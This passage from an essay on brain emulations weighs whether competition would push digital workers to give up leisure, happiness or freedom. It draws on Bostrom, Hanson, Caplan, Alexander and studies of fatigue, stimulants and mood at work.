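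The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares the future with Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that outcompeted the originals it had mutated from. It argues that people would be tempted to get rid of whatever new technology made unnecessary, and that if one person refused, somebody else would do it. The essay is about people choosing to change themselves (conversion), but the RNA is a better example of displacement, since RNA strands can't choose to change.

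Conversion can start long before displacement has gone far. Bostrom argues that a state that expects to lose out to rivals if it keeps supporting leisure may cut back before any of them has overtaken it, so the effects of selection appear almost at once. A worker could act early for the same reason. Suppose only one lawyer in a thousand has been edited, but an ordinary lawyer expects that in a few years she won't be able to pay for her hardware. She might take the edit this year, while she still has clients. If enough lawyers reason like this, the profession could change in far fewer than 283 rounds, even if their forecast is wrong.

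### All work and no fun

This could end in the future of drab, repetitive work that Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy games, jokes and friendship because doing so was adaptive in their evolutionary past, and he sees no good reason to be confident that it will stay adaptive. The fittest minds of the future might instead spend all their time improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

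He offers this as a possibility and says he does not know whether it is the default outcome. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution can be trusted to keep improving things. The scenario does not require workers to love what they do, though *Superintelligence 18* lists probable selection for "pro-work individuals" as one consideration in whether emulations would be happy working all the time.

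Bostrom supports the scenario by claiming that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning our desires no longer fit the conditions we live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that people would slowly evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control.

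The disequilibrium explains why so many people can afford leisure at present, since they have not turned their extra wealth into extra children. Bostrom acknowledges that it does not explain why they want leisure, because our Pleistocene ancestors already did many things with no obvious practical use. A taste for play therefore survived a very long period of natural selection, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition always removes it. The comparison is limited, though, because those ancestors could not buy a copy of themselves with an evening's wages, as digital workers might.

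### Losing ground while getting richer

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious minds that keep interests for their own sake. He says other minds could outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, or they could live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept falling.

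Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One takes time off and its wealth grows by 8% a year, while the other only works and its wealth grows by 10%. After a century, the group that takes time off is about 2,200 times as rich as it was, and the other is about 13,800 times as rich. The first group's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 14%.

A worker's savings largely determine whether she stops running or only loses share. When the wage has fallen to 1.33, the 12-hour worker is short by 8 units a day. With no savings, she soon stops running. Savings of 36,500 units, a little over four years of her hardware costs, would cover the gap indefinitely at a return of 8% a year. She could keep her four hours of rest each day, but her wealth would stop growing and her share of the total would fall faster than the leisured group's.

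Hanson was not very alarmed by the second kind of defeat. He wrote in 1994 that people who don't want to be among the highly copied uploads should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom considers this defeat a disaster even if nobody loses anything they own, because the minds that only work would take space, sunlight and matter that others could have used for something worthwhile. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from much more powerful competitors in the long run.

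Their disagreement is partly about whether to count how well the leisured people live or how most of the world's resources are used. A 2,200-fold gain for the leisured people is hard to complain about, but most resources go into work, and whether that is bad depends on what the workers' lives are like.

### When a costly trait survives

The blogger Peter McCluskey takes up these worries in *Ems Evolve* (2017). He uses X for whatever people value and fear losing, such as consciousness or fun, and compares two extremes. If X could vanish only in a single, recognisable step, people would have a clear chance to refuse. He suspects that anyone who gave it up as soon as it conflicted with other goals never cared about it much. If X consists of a million small features, a mind could repeatedly give up one feature to have twice as much of all the others. Each trade may look sensible, but eventually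 little of X remains. McCluskey expects incentives to do more damage in this second case.

He is not very worried about the all-work scenario, because he thinks minds could be designed to enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He does see a danger that the tiny disadvantage of storing whatever makes a mind value fun might add up over enough cycles of reproduction. By the spread formula, if valuing fun slowed a lineage's growth by 0.1% per round, a rival lineage that didn't value fun would need about 13,800 rounds to grow from one in a million to half the population. At a round a week, that is roughly 265 years.

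McCluskey is also relatively optimistic that the world can coordinate when obeying an agreement takes little sacrifice. A trait that is only a slight competitive disadvantage, unlike needing eight hours of sleep, is therefore protected in two ways, since selection against it is slow and few people have much reason to break a rule that preserves it.

He asks whether society could wait until unwanted types reached 1% of the population and suppress them then. Such a type would take 94 rounds to grow from 1% to half the population with a 5% advantage, or 11 rounds with a 50% advantage. McCluskey expects the gains from altering an existing emulation to be small enough to leave time to react.

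Minds that love leisure might also compete by postponing it. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that natural selection selects for patience, and rejects the common picture of a future that falls into cutthroat competition. A patient lawyer who wanted a long holiday could work as hard as any workaholic, invest her earnings in copies of herself and take the holiday later. McCluskey imagines everyone working hard until all the matter within reach is in use and the best possible probes are on their way to the rest of the universe. After that, there would be no good reason to work more, and all the local resources could go to fun.

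For that to happen, the copies would have to keep wanting the holiday through thousands of rounds of hard work, and be safe enough to stop working. McCluskey concedes that constantly having to defend against hostile neighbours could prevent them from stopping, though he guesses that this would happen only at a few boundaries between very dissimilar civilisations.

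## Would the most productive worker give up rest and leisure?

A lawyer who patiently puts off her holiday for thousands of rounds of copying still wants the holiday. The selection argument depends on whether she would draft better contracts if she stopped wanting it. An 18-hour worker earns 50% more than a 12-hour worker only if her extra six hours are as productive as the first 12.

Hanson expects the most productive digital workers to be workaholics who still take breaks, let their minds wander and keep up friendships. Scott Alexander expects edits that remove every thought unrelated to the task. Bryan Caplan expects owners to copy the most docile people they can find and hold the copies as slaves.

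### Workaholics with friends

The introduction to *The Age of Em* describes most ems as copies of about a thousand very able people, comparable to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. They love their jobs and work hard for at least half their waking hours. Hanson suggests they work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, which would be 84 hours a week with no days off.

People have come fairly close to giving up rest and leisure before. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. In comments on Econlib (2013), the economic historian Mark Koyama gave a best estimate of 3,356 hours a year for men in London in 1830, or about 65 a week if they took no holidays. So ordinary brains can keep up very long hours. However, these figures measure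 only time worked, and a man in his seventieth hour may have been getting little done.

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander thinks employers could go much further. Stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil focus the mind on the task at hand, and he argues that their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, would hardly matter to an emulation. It has no body to harm, engineers could confine the effect to one part of the brain, and a firm could reload any mind that went wrong from a backup. Employers would then have no reason not to keep every worker on stimulants all the time. If employers also controlled workers' reward centres, Alexander thinks the workers would never think, or want to think, about anything but the job.

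Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates what human habits do. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks repairing and repurposing them makes more sense than discarding them. Breaks raise output, he writes, and the gain does not seem to depend much on the worker's motivation. When workers let their minds wander, they neglect the current task but look for hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who spend time on relationships and office politics, and love and sex can help people form relationships.

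A wandering mind can help a worker do her job. A lawyer who drifts from clause 14 to a dispute she handled last year may notice that clause 14 contradicts clause 3, and catching that is worth money to her client. Office politics, by contrast, may be worth nothing to the firm. If she wins a promotion by playing golf with the senior partner, she gains at a colleague's expense. A firm that chose which workers to copy by measuring their output would have less reason to reward office politics, although charm would still help her win clients.

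Even an interest that doesn't interfere with work can be expensive. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that a company would gladly switch to an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If engineers could turn off the circuits behind the lawyer's interest in painting without affecting anything else, the firm would save money even if painting had never taken time away from work.

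### What a break is worth

Hanson's fatigue figures, a loss of about 0.1% for each minute of work and a gain of about 1% for each minute of rest, also give a rough estimate of how breaks affect output. Suppose the lawyer rests for six minutes after each hour of work. Her performance falls from 100% to 94% during the hour, averaging 97%, and recovers during the break. Counting the breaks, she produces about 88% of what a mind that never tired would produce in the same time. If she worked for 12 hours without a break and her performance kept falling at the same rate, she would end the day at 28% and average 64%. Breaks would therefore raise her daily output by almost 40%.

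An edit that eliminated this kind of fatigue would raise output by about a further 13%, from 88% to 100%. That gain would be valuable in a competitive market, but it is much smaller than Alexander's account might suggest.

A short-lived copy, however, benefits from a break only if it works long enough afterwards to make up the lost minutes. On the same figures, a copy that runs for less than about an hour and a half gets more done without one.

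The figures look more exact than the research behind them. One of Hanson's two sources, Trougakos and Hideg's *Momentary work recovery* (2009), mainly proposes a theory of how different kinds of break restore people's mood and self-control. Patricia Albulescu, Coralia Sulea and colleagues later pooled 22 studies of breaks of ten minutes or less, with 2,335 participants, according to Men's Health Australia's *Research Suggests We Should All Be Taking 10-Minute Micro-Breaks At Work*. Allwork.Space reports that people who took such breaks felt more energetic, but that the researchers could not conclude whether the breaks improved people's work.

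NHFT Libraries Daily Health News' *Short works breaks do not prevent mental fatigue or increase efficiency* (2023) summarises an experiment in which healthy men spent a simulated office day on tasks involving attention, memory and learning. Those who took a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes of work were more likely to become mentally exhausted. These breaks gave them more rest than Hanson's figures call for, but did not prevent the decline.

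What people do in a break may matter too. Baylor University's *New Research Confirms How to Take Better Workday Breaks* describes a study in which the management researchers Emily Hunter and Cindy Wu had 95 employees record 959 breaks over a working week. The workers benefited most from breaks spent doing something they preferred to do, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How to Give Workers a (Better) Break*. The workers reported these benefits themselves, so the study is weak evidence about output. If the finding holds, however, it is a problem for Alexander's edit. A lawyer who prefers drafting to everything else has nothing restful to do in her break, but she still needs the break if her brain tires like a human one.

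### Longer weeks and shorter nights

Some of the best evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, when the government had suspended its limits on working time. A survey of eight arms factories in early 1916 found that more than a third of the men aged 41 and over worked 70 to 100 hours a week. A government committee on the health of munitions workers sent investigators to measure how output varied with hours.

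Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014) reanalysed their records. Most of the workers were women whose pay depended on how much they produced, which gave the investigators a clear measure of output. Weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5. Output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, which Quartz's *You really can work longer hours without killing your productivity* gives as 49 hours a week. Beyond that, extra hours still added output, but less and less.

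The committee itself had gone further, holding that people who worked seven days a week produced only six days' output, and that cutting very long hours would not reduce output at all. Pencavel cites a similar conjecture that the economist Edward Denison later made about American workers. Denison thought that people on a 49-hour week would produce just as much if they worked a little less, but that cutting a 40-hour week by 10% would reduce output by about 6%.

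For an emulation, it matters a great deal whether extra hours add a little output or none. A human employer who pays by the hour stops asking for overtime when an extra hour brings in less than the wage. But an emulation who lives continuously uses hardware all day whether she works or not, so she gains from working another hour if it adds anything to the week's total. At a subsistence wage, she can afford leisure only once more work would add nothing. If Denison was right, that point comes at about 49 hours, and Hanson's 84-hour workaholic wastes 35 hours a week. Pencavel's results put the point later, but the longest week in his data is shorter than 84 hours.

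*Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) uses the same kind of records to study adjacent weeks, and argues that a long week also lowers later output because it leaves too little time to recover. A firm that uses short-lived copies avoids this loss because it can discontinue a tired copy, instead of letting it recover, as soon as a fresh one would do better with the same hardware. Human fatigue then gives the firm a reason to run each copy for less time, but no reason to give evenings off to anyone but the original.

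It is uncertain how far this applies to a mind without a body. Munitions workers handled explosives and poisonous chemicals that turned some of the women's skin yellow. An emulated lawyer would have none of that physical strain, so her threshold could be higher, though she would still get bored and stressed. Pencavel also had few observations, and hours varied from week to week partly because of illness and shortages of materials, which may also have affected output directly. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, he chose the 49-hour point partly because 48 hours became the international standard after the war, and he allowed that the threshold might be higher for other workers. The same article mentions a second study, of part-time workers, that found no threshold, with a 1% increase in hours raising output by about 0.9%.

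Employers could also choose workers who naturally need less sleep. A few people sleep only about six hours a night throughout their lives without apparent harm, and geneticists have traced the trait in some families to rare mutations. If a firm scanned one of them, an accurate emulation should still need only six hours. If she worked during the two hours she saved, she would work 14 hours a day and have a 17% advantage over a 12-hour worker, without any edit. These people show that a healthy brain can need less than eight hours of sleep, but not that it could manage on two or none.

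### Stimulants and hard problems

Alexander's prediction depends on a more motivated worker also being a better one. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this with methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil, three drugs that healthy people take in the hope of working better. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session, each person took a standard adult dose of one drug or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which.

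Participants then tried to solve eight knapsack problems. Each problem gives a set of items with different weights and values, and the aim is to choose the most valuable combination that a bag can carry. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of items, so a good solver needs a system instead of trying them at random. Participants tried each problem twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

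The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. Participants on methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine also moved items in and out of the bag more often. But the chance of finding the best solution, about 50% overall, did not change significantly, and the average value of the items people chose fell slightly. Each move added less value, and their first attempt at filling the bag was more random.

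People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker participants tended to improve relative to the others. The averages don't show this result, which may be the most important one for emulations. A firm that copies only exceptional people would be giving the drugs to the people they seem most likely to harm.

Bowman and colleagues suggest that the drugs make effort feel easier and rewards larger while making the effort itself less effective. That harm is not a bodily side effect, so removing the body would not remove it. Alexander could answer that a single dose of a drug that acts on the whole brain is a crude tool, and that a firm could try a million variations on copies of one lawyer and keep only the version that raised her output. But to get the result he describes, engineers would have to change how effort and rewards feel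 without making the effort less effective, and nobody knows whether they can.

Stimulants may be better suited to duller work. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, describes research in which methylphenidate increased students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. The effects on ability are uneven. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a pooled analysis of controlled trials that found methylphenidate had some benefit for memory but did not significantly improve attention or planning and self-control. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate mainly help healthy people to remember material later. An employer could use such a drug to keep somebody checking invoices, but these findings are poor evidence that it could make someone a tireless negotiator.

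### Caplan's docile slaves

Hanson reasons from ordinary people to emulations, but he also holds that firms would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. In his first Econlib critique, Caplan asks why that group would not be the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint.

Caplan later argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. The humans who made the first copies would decide which brains to use and what conditions the copies woke up in, and they could choose slavery. He thinks that, morals and law aside, an owner's only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is not knowing how much they can do. An owner of emulations could find out by testing a few dozen copies. Caplan sees little reason for human control to end as the economy grows, because workers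 chosen for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion. He concludes that a large majority of emulations would be slaves in effect, "with little human personality".

*Robin's Turing Test*, a post on the blog Bet On It, argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything to frighten them into compliance. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this purpose.

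Much of Hanson's book depends on this dispute. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages from three parts of the book and judged it 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted the same verdicts and got 63% wrong. He calculated that the figure would fall to 31% if Caplan did not think of emulations as robot-like.

Hanson answers this most fully in *Oarsman Pay Parable*. A boss who can watch every oarsman in a galley can force each one to row hard. If he knows only the ship's arrival time, he can't tell laziness from bad weather, and neither punishments nor bonuses work well. Workers also gain whenever they know something about the job that the boss does not. This gain, which economists call an information rent, can be extra pay or an easier day.

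An owner could use Caplan's test copies to learn how good the lawyer generally is, but not whether the other side was bluffing in a particular negotiation. The lawyer has to judge that herself, and if the owner cannot check her judgement, he needs her to care about getting it right. If she resents him, she can leave a loophole in the contract that nobody finds for years.

This is a strong argument against relying on fear, which Caplan also expects owners to use. It is weaker against docility, since a worker who is content to serve has no wish to leave loopholes. Hanson's argument against docility is that a trait that helps in one respect need not be an advantage overall. Being tall helps a worker reach high shelves but makes it harder to fit into small tunnels. An employee who never questions an order is easy to manage but bad at jobs that call for initiative or persuasion.

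*The Future of Slavery* found little data, but it reports that personality researchers group docility with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness to new ideas. In most jobs, neurotic people are less productive and agreeable people are more productive, while the effect of openness depends on the job. These are correlations among ordinary people, though, and a firm that needs only one suitable person can look for somebody who is both docile and calm.

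History gives limited support to either economist. Hanson writes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in this review were wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. But Hanson grants that past numbers matter little once people can be copied, because copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every job that suited slavery.

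The treatment of slaves in different jobs is more informative. Owners closely controlled slaves who rowed, mined or picked cotton, and often inflicted pain on them. They gave slave artisans and slaves in cities more freedom, and let some earn money and buy their way out of slavery. Hanson attributes this difference to the complexity of the work. Caplan partly agrees. He thinks owners treated artisans and city slaves better because they could not tell how productive those slaves were, but he attributes the better treatment of household slaves to sympathy.

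Hanson has two further reasons to doubt that slavery would be common. The first scans would destroy the brains of successful people who volunteered, and such people would not volunteer for slavery. And when wages are close to subsistence, there is little to gain from owning a worker. If a free emulation earns 10% more than she costs to run, an owner can take that 10% and any extra work he can get out of her, but he has to pay to guard her. These arguments are only partly reassuring, because Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change, and a docile worker needs hardly any guarding.

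Hanson's and Caplan's predictions about personality are closer than their argument suggests. Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat more submissive than workers today, and to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less. He points out that workers in rich countries already put up with more ranking and open domination than most foragers or farmers would have accepted. Caplan is probably right that firms would pay for obedience. But he has not shown that firms could make workers as obedient as he describes without harming their judgement, and he names no group of workers in which the most docile are the most productive. Hanson's best evidence is that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. But those people can quit, so their employers have never been able to learn what a talented person who would never leave is worth.

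### Which jobs suit a single-minded worker

A narrow mind has the advantage when the task is short, somebody else has already defined it, and the employer can check the result. Searching ten thousand leases for a missing signature is one example. The worker does not need to consider whether signatures are the right thing to look for, and if each copy runs for only an hour, it does not need breaks or friends.

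Negotiating a merger is different, because the lawyer has to guess what the other side fears, notice a problem that nobody asked her to look for, and persuade people who do not have to agree with her. She also has to remember what she learned last month. Hanson told a reader in the comments on Econlib that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. In such work, a mind with wider interests has a commercial advantage, and so does a worker whose employer trusts her and treats her well.

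If short-lived copies do most of the work, as Hanson expects, most of the minds running at any moment could be close to what Alexander describes, while the originals live much more like those Hanson describes. A firm could let an original lawyer read, travel and argue with her friends for years because this makes her better at her job, then switch on a focus edit in each copy it makes of her. Whether it would do so for every task depends on how often a wandering mind notices something valuable within the hour, which may be fairly often in contract law.

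How deeply engineers can edit brains affects all three predictions. Hanson told Fitch that he treats emulations as hard to modify partly as a simplifying assumption, and compared this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. If they are in fact hard to modify, firms will mostly have to choose among existing people and make small changes to them. The best negotiator they can find will probably care about her family and enjoy discussing films, and nobody will know how to remove these interests without making her worse at negotiating.

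Caplan's prediction needs less editing than Alexander's, because a firm can look for docile people and copy them as they are. It might fill the lease-checking jobs this way almost immediately. For the merger, it would need somebody who is brilliant at reading and persuading others but never uses those abilities for her own benefit. Such people may be rare, and an edit to produce one would have to be fairly precise.

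Tom West, another reader commenting on Econlib, doubted that anyone could emulate a whole brain without learning how to change almost everything about it, especially with endless copies to experiment on. Hanson's assumption looks safest in the early years of emulation, and he limits his claim about thoughtful workers to that period. Breaks help because human brains tire, and daydreams help because people have no better way to notice some kinds of mistake. If engineers could make the lawyer check every clause against every other clause without getting tired or bored, the firm would no longer have a reason to pay for the time she spends daydreaming.

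## Would efficient workers enjoy their work?

If engineers altered the contract lawyer so that she could check clauses all day without getting tired or bored, she might be happy, anxious or in no particular mood while she worked. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging how such a worker would feel by imagining oneself in her place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that is weak evidence about a mind altered for the job.

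### The most productive mood

Bostrom considers a lightly regulated market where investors could edit an emulated worker's mood directly. They would choose whichever mood earned them the most, so her happiness would depend on which moods make people productive in her job, and hardly at all on her hours or surroundings.

Bostrom looks for clues in how people feel now. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness is this common, it may have helped human minds function, and it might help emulated ones too. He finds this argument weak, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not help a modified mind in a virtual office.

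Cheerfulness may also have evolved as a signal. A cheerful person seems healthy, well liked and confident of continued good luck, which may have made such people popular. If so, evolution made us happier than we need to be to get things done, and competition would preserve the extra happiness only while it still impresses others, which it can't do when a copy works alone for an hour.

Bostrom suggests that cheerful workers might be worse at their jobs because they may be more prone to flights of fancy, and that a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be the most productive attitude in most lines of work. He presents this as a possibility that nobody has ruled out. He thinks it just as possible that joyful eagerness works best, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

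Selection for people who like work does not settle it either, since duty or fear may drive a worker just as hard.

Bostrom assumes that investors could control workers' moods almost completely. If engineers could make only small changes, as Hanson assumes, firms would mostly have to accept the moods of the people they copied. How people feel at work today would then be better evidence of how digital workers would feel than Bostrom allows. But the surveys he cites measure happiness in general, and people feel worse than usual while working.

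### How people feel at work

*Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) used a British smartphone app that signalled people at random times. Users rated how happy and how relaxed they felt, then picked what they were doing from a list of 40 activities. The main analysis covers 20,946 people in paid work, who sent more than 1.3 million reports.

The same person was about 8 points less happy, on a 100-point scale, when working than when not working. After accounting for other activities at the same time, the drop was 5.4 points. Only being ill in bed lowered happiness more, by 20.4 points. Queueing lowered it by 3.5 points and travelling by 1.5.

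Despite the low ranking, people were far from miserable while working. Their average happiness was about 61 when they were working and 69 when they were not. Work lowered happiness by 6.5 points at the workplace but by only 2.9 at home, and people who were chatting while they worked were about as happy as when they were not working. Working after 6 p.m. on a weekday lowered happiness by another 2.6 points, which suggests that people with 12-hour days would enjoy their work less.

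The drop was also larger for people with partners. Bryson and MacKerron suggest this may be because such people enjoy the rest of their lives more. If so, some of the unhappiness of work comes from wanting to be somewhere else, and an edit that weakened the lawyer's other interests would remove that part.

The app's users were richer and younger than the British population, but studies of other groups found similar results. Bryson and MacKerron cite research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who had 909 employed women reconstruct the previous day. Working ranked above only commuting for good feelings, and produced more bad feelings than any other activity. For *Happy at Work in Africa?* (2022), Cook, Kabubo-Mariara and Kimuyu collected 9,559 reports in rural Kenya. People there were less happy and in more pain while working, whether the work was a formal job, casual labour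 or collecting resources such as water.

### Absorbed but less happy

An older study, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre's *Optimal experience in work and leisure* (1989), seems to point the other way. It followed 78 workers for a week, also signaling them at random times, to study flow. This is a state of absorption in which people feel in control of a demanding task and lose track of time. The great majority of flow experiences happened at work, yet people were more motivated during leisure, which is odd if flow is so rewarding.

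Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people judge their wishes by social convention, and that many don't know how to organise their free time. Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, criticise the method. The earlier study counted people as being in flow whenever a task's challenge and their own skill were both above their personal average, which happens more often at work. It also asked whether they would rather be doing something else, but somebody who likes her job can still prefer an evening with her partner.

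Engeser and Baumann asked 100 employees about absorption and mood directly and received 4,504 complete reports. These are the average scores, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Stress and worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |

People were slightly more absorbed at work than in active leisure, but less happy and more stressed. The two sets of findings don't conflict, because absorption and happiness are different. People in flow may feel no joy at the time, though they often report it afterwards. Engeser and Baumann looked for this later joy and found that flow at work did not make people happier in the leisure that followed. Their signals were about two hours apart, so they could have missed a brief effect.

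People also felt they had more at stake during work than during active leisure, which explained why they were more absorbed in work. When the stakes at work were higher, people were more absorbed but no happier. An emulation whose pay barely covers her hardware has a lot at stake, so she could be deeply absorbed for 12 hours a day without being particularly happy.

But flow and happiness can go together. Gardening, painting and making music scored 5.72 for flow and 5.68 for happiness, both well above the scores for work. To get both from a worker, a firm would need to find or make somebody who feels about contracts the way other people feel about gardening.

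### The people firms would copy

Firms would copy exceptional people, whose moods may be very different from the average person's. Hanson argues that productive people are happier, so the emulation world does well on the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He also expects the most productive emulations to be less neurotic than most people.

But productive people may be happier partly because they are successful. A star lawyer today enjoys high pay and her colleagues' admiration, while her millionth copy would earn roughly what she costs to run. Hanson answers, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, that poverty would hurt less where most people are poor, because it would not carry the same low status. That should help when a copy compares herself with her neighbours, but she would also remember being rich.

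Happiness could make people more productive. Bryson and MacKerron cite an experiment in which workers randomly chosen to work from home became both more productive and more satisfied. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because working from home may have improved their output and their mood separately.

Evidence on workaholics is less encouraging. Menghini, Spagnoli and Balducci (2023), in *Uncovering the main and interacting impact of workaholism on momentary hedonic tone*, analysed 1,502 mood reports from 139 office workers over three working days. People with stronger workaholic tendencies were in a worse mood while working, but this link appeared in women and not in men.

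The questionnaire measured how compulsively and how excessively people worked, but not whether they enjoyed it. It therefore identifies people who want to work, whether or not they like it. Hanson's contented workaholics may be a different group, but a firm that selected for long hours could easily end up with compulsive workers.

Menghini and colleagues also found that the mood of less workaholic people fell by nearly one point on a seven-point scale over the day, while that of strongly workaholic people hardly changed. This result was less robust than the others. If it holds, a firm that wanted people who could endure a 12-hour day might choose those whose mood was slightly low but did not fall further.

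### Comfort without a body

Hanson also argues that emulations could have a good life at subsistence wages because they would be spared hunger, sickness, physical pain, exhaustion, hard labour and sudden unexpected death. They could have excellent entertainment, and a comfortable retirement once they were no longer competitive. Bostrom adds that virtual scenery is cheap, so they might work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon.

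Abolishing illness would help, since being ill in bed was the only activity that app users found worse than work. But most people are seldom ill in bed, whereas an emulation would work for half of every day.

The economists Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl estimated how changes in American jobs since 1950 have affected how workers feel, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. They applied recent data on how people feel in each occupation to the mix of occupations in 1950. By this estimate, today's mix involves less pain and tiredness but more stress. They assumed that each job felt the same in 1950 as it does now, so the estimate is only suggestive. A contract lawyer already works at a desk, so losing her body would remove few of the troubles of her working day.

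A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that emulations who cared about comfort would lose out to others who thought only about their jobs. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right, but luxurious surroundings do little for a worker who is too anxious about the job to notice them.

### Why owners might use pain

Hanson says only that emulations *need not* suffer hunger, pain or death. In his Econlib review, Caplan asks why their creators would not threaten them with these to make them work, and carry out the threats often enough to be believed.

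Hanson argued in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever inflict pain, which suggests that it is of little use to them. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers tried it. Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely on slave labourers, who could not quit. Caplan adds that even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time, and he considers this fear a powerful motivator.

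Caplan is right that the rarity of pain in workplaces people can leave is weak evidence about workplaces they can't leave. Hanson gives a stronger response on Overcoming Bias. He says that the slaves of those regimes were not known for their productivity and that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine, physical labour. Employers who want workers to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others mostly motivate them in other ways. He thinks emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, and he doubts that torture would make those people more productive in the long run.

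The nuclear scientists are an awkward case for Hanson because their work was creative. But Caplan does not show how much of their effort came from fear, and a threat of execution differs from regular pain.

Searching leases for missing signatures is also a difficult case for Hanson, because it is routine and easy to check but not physical. He expects automation to leave most emulations with at least modestly challenging jobs, so such cases would be less common. Even so, he predicts in his chapter summaries that stronger competition will encourage "more job punishment", though this could mean dismissal or lost pay.

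An employer may prefer to threaten human workers because rewards cost money. This reason mostly disappears if the employer can edit a digital worker's feelings directly, since a minute of pleasure should need about as much hardware as a minute of pain. Threatening to delete a copy that will end this evening anyway is also unlikely to achieve much. An owner who could make the lawyer eager to find missing signatures would have little reason to hurt her.

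### Good feelings and better ones

A mind might not need bad feelings. Suppose the lawyer's feelings run from −10 to 10, and she feels −3 when she overlooks an error, −1 when her draft is adequate and 2 when it is excellent. If we add 6 to each number, she feels 3, 5 and 8. She still has the same reason to look for errors, because the differences between the numbers haven't changed.

Suppose a digital lawyer always picks the option x with the highest u(x), where u(x) is how good she feels about x. Adding a constant b to all her feelings doesn't change which option she picks, because the option that maximises u(x) also maximises u(x) + b. If b is large enough, a second lawyer who differs only by this constant never has a bad moment, but she writes the same contracts at the same speed.

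Competition alone would not favour the lawyer who enjoys her work. Clients pay for contracts, and both lawyers produce the same ones at the same cost, so neither type earns more or multiplies faster. If the lawyer controlled her own settings, she would presumably choose to enjoy the work, since she would lose nothing by it. An investor who controlled them would have no financial reason to choose either setting, and might leave them as they were.

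Real brains may be less simple than this. A slight loss of pleasure might get her attention more slowly than alarm would. Constant good cheer might make her careless, or it might give her more energy. Any such effect would give one type an advantage. A type of lawyer that grew only 1% faster per weekly copying round could go from one in a million to half the population in about 27 years, whether that type was miserable or happier.

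In the longer run, Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might disappear. A more advanced artificial mind could act on an explicit numerical ranking of outcomes and might have nothing that corresponds to either feeling.

The two lawyers would also differ if they could choose to stop existing. The first might prefer that to another day at −3, and an owner who kept losing workers this way would have a reason to make them happier. Bostrom recommends this option, along with some way for others to intervene if things went badly. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide. But if the firm keeps a saved file of the lawyer from that morning, it can start her again with no memory of having quit, so the right would protect her only if she could also delete the file.

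## Is a love of work acquired under pressure an adaptive preference?

A lawyer who could set her own feelings might choose to enjoy contracts, and few people would object. The choice is more troubling if she makes it because her pay has fallen and she can no longer afford the things she used to enjoy. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms or changes it because her options are limited. Many distrust such preferences but disagree about why. Some object to how the preference arose, some to what the person prefers, and some only if the person would reject the preference on reflection.

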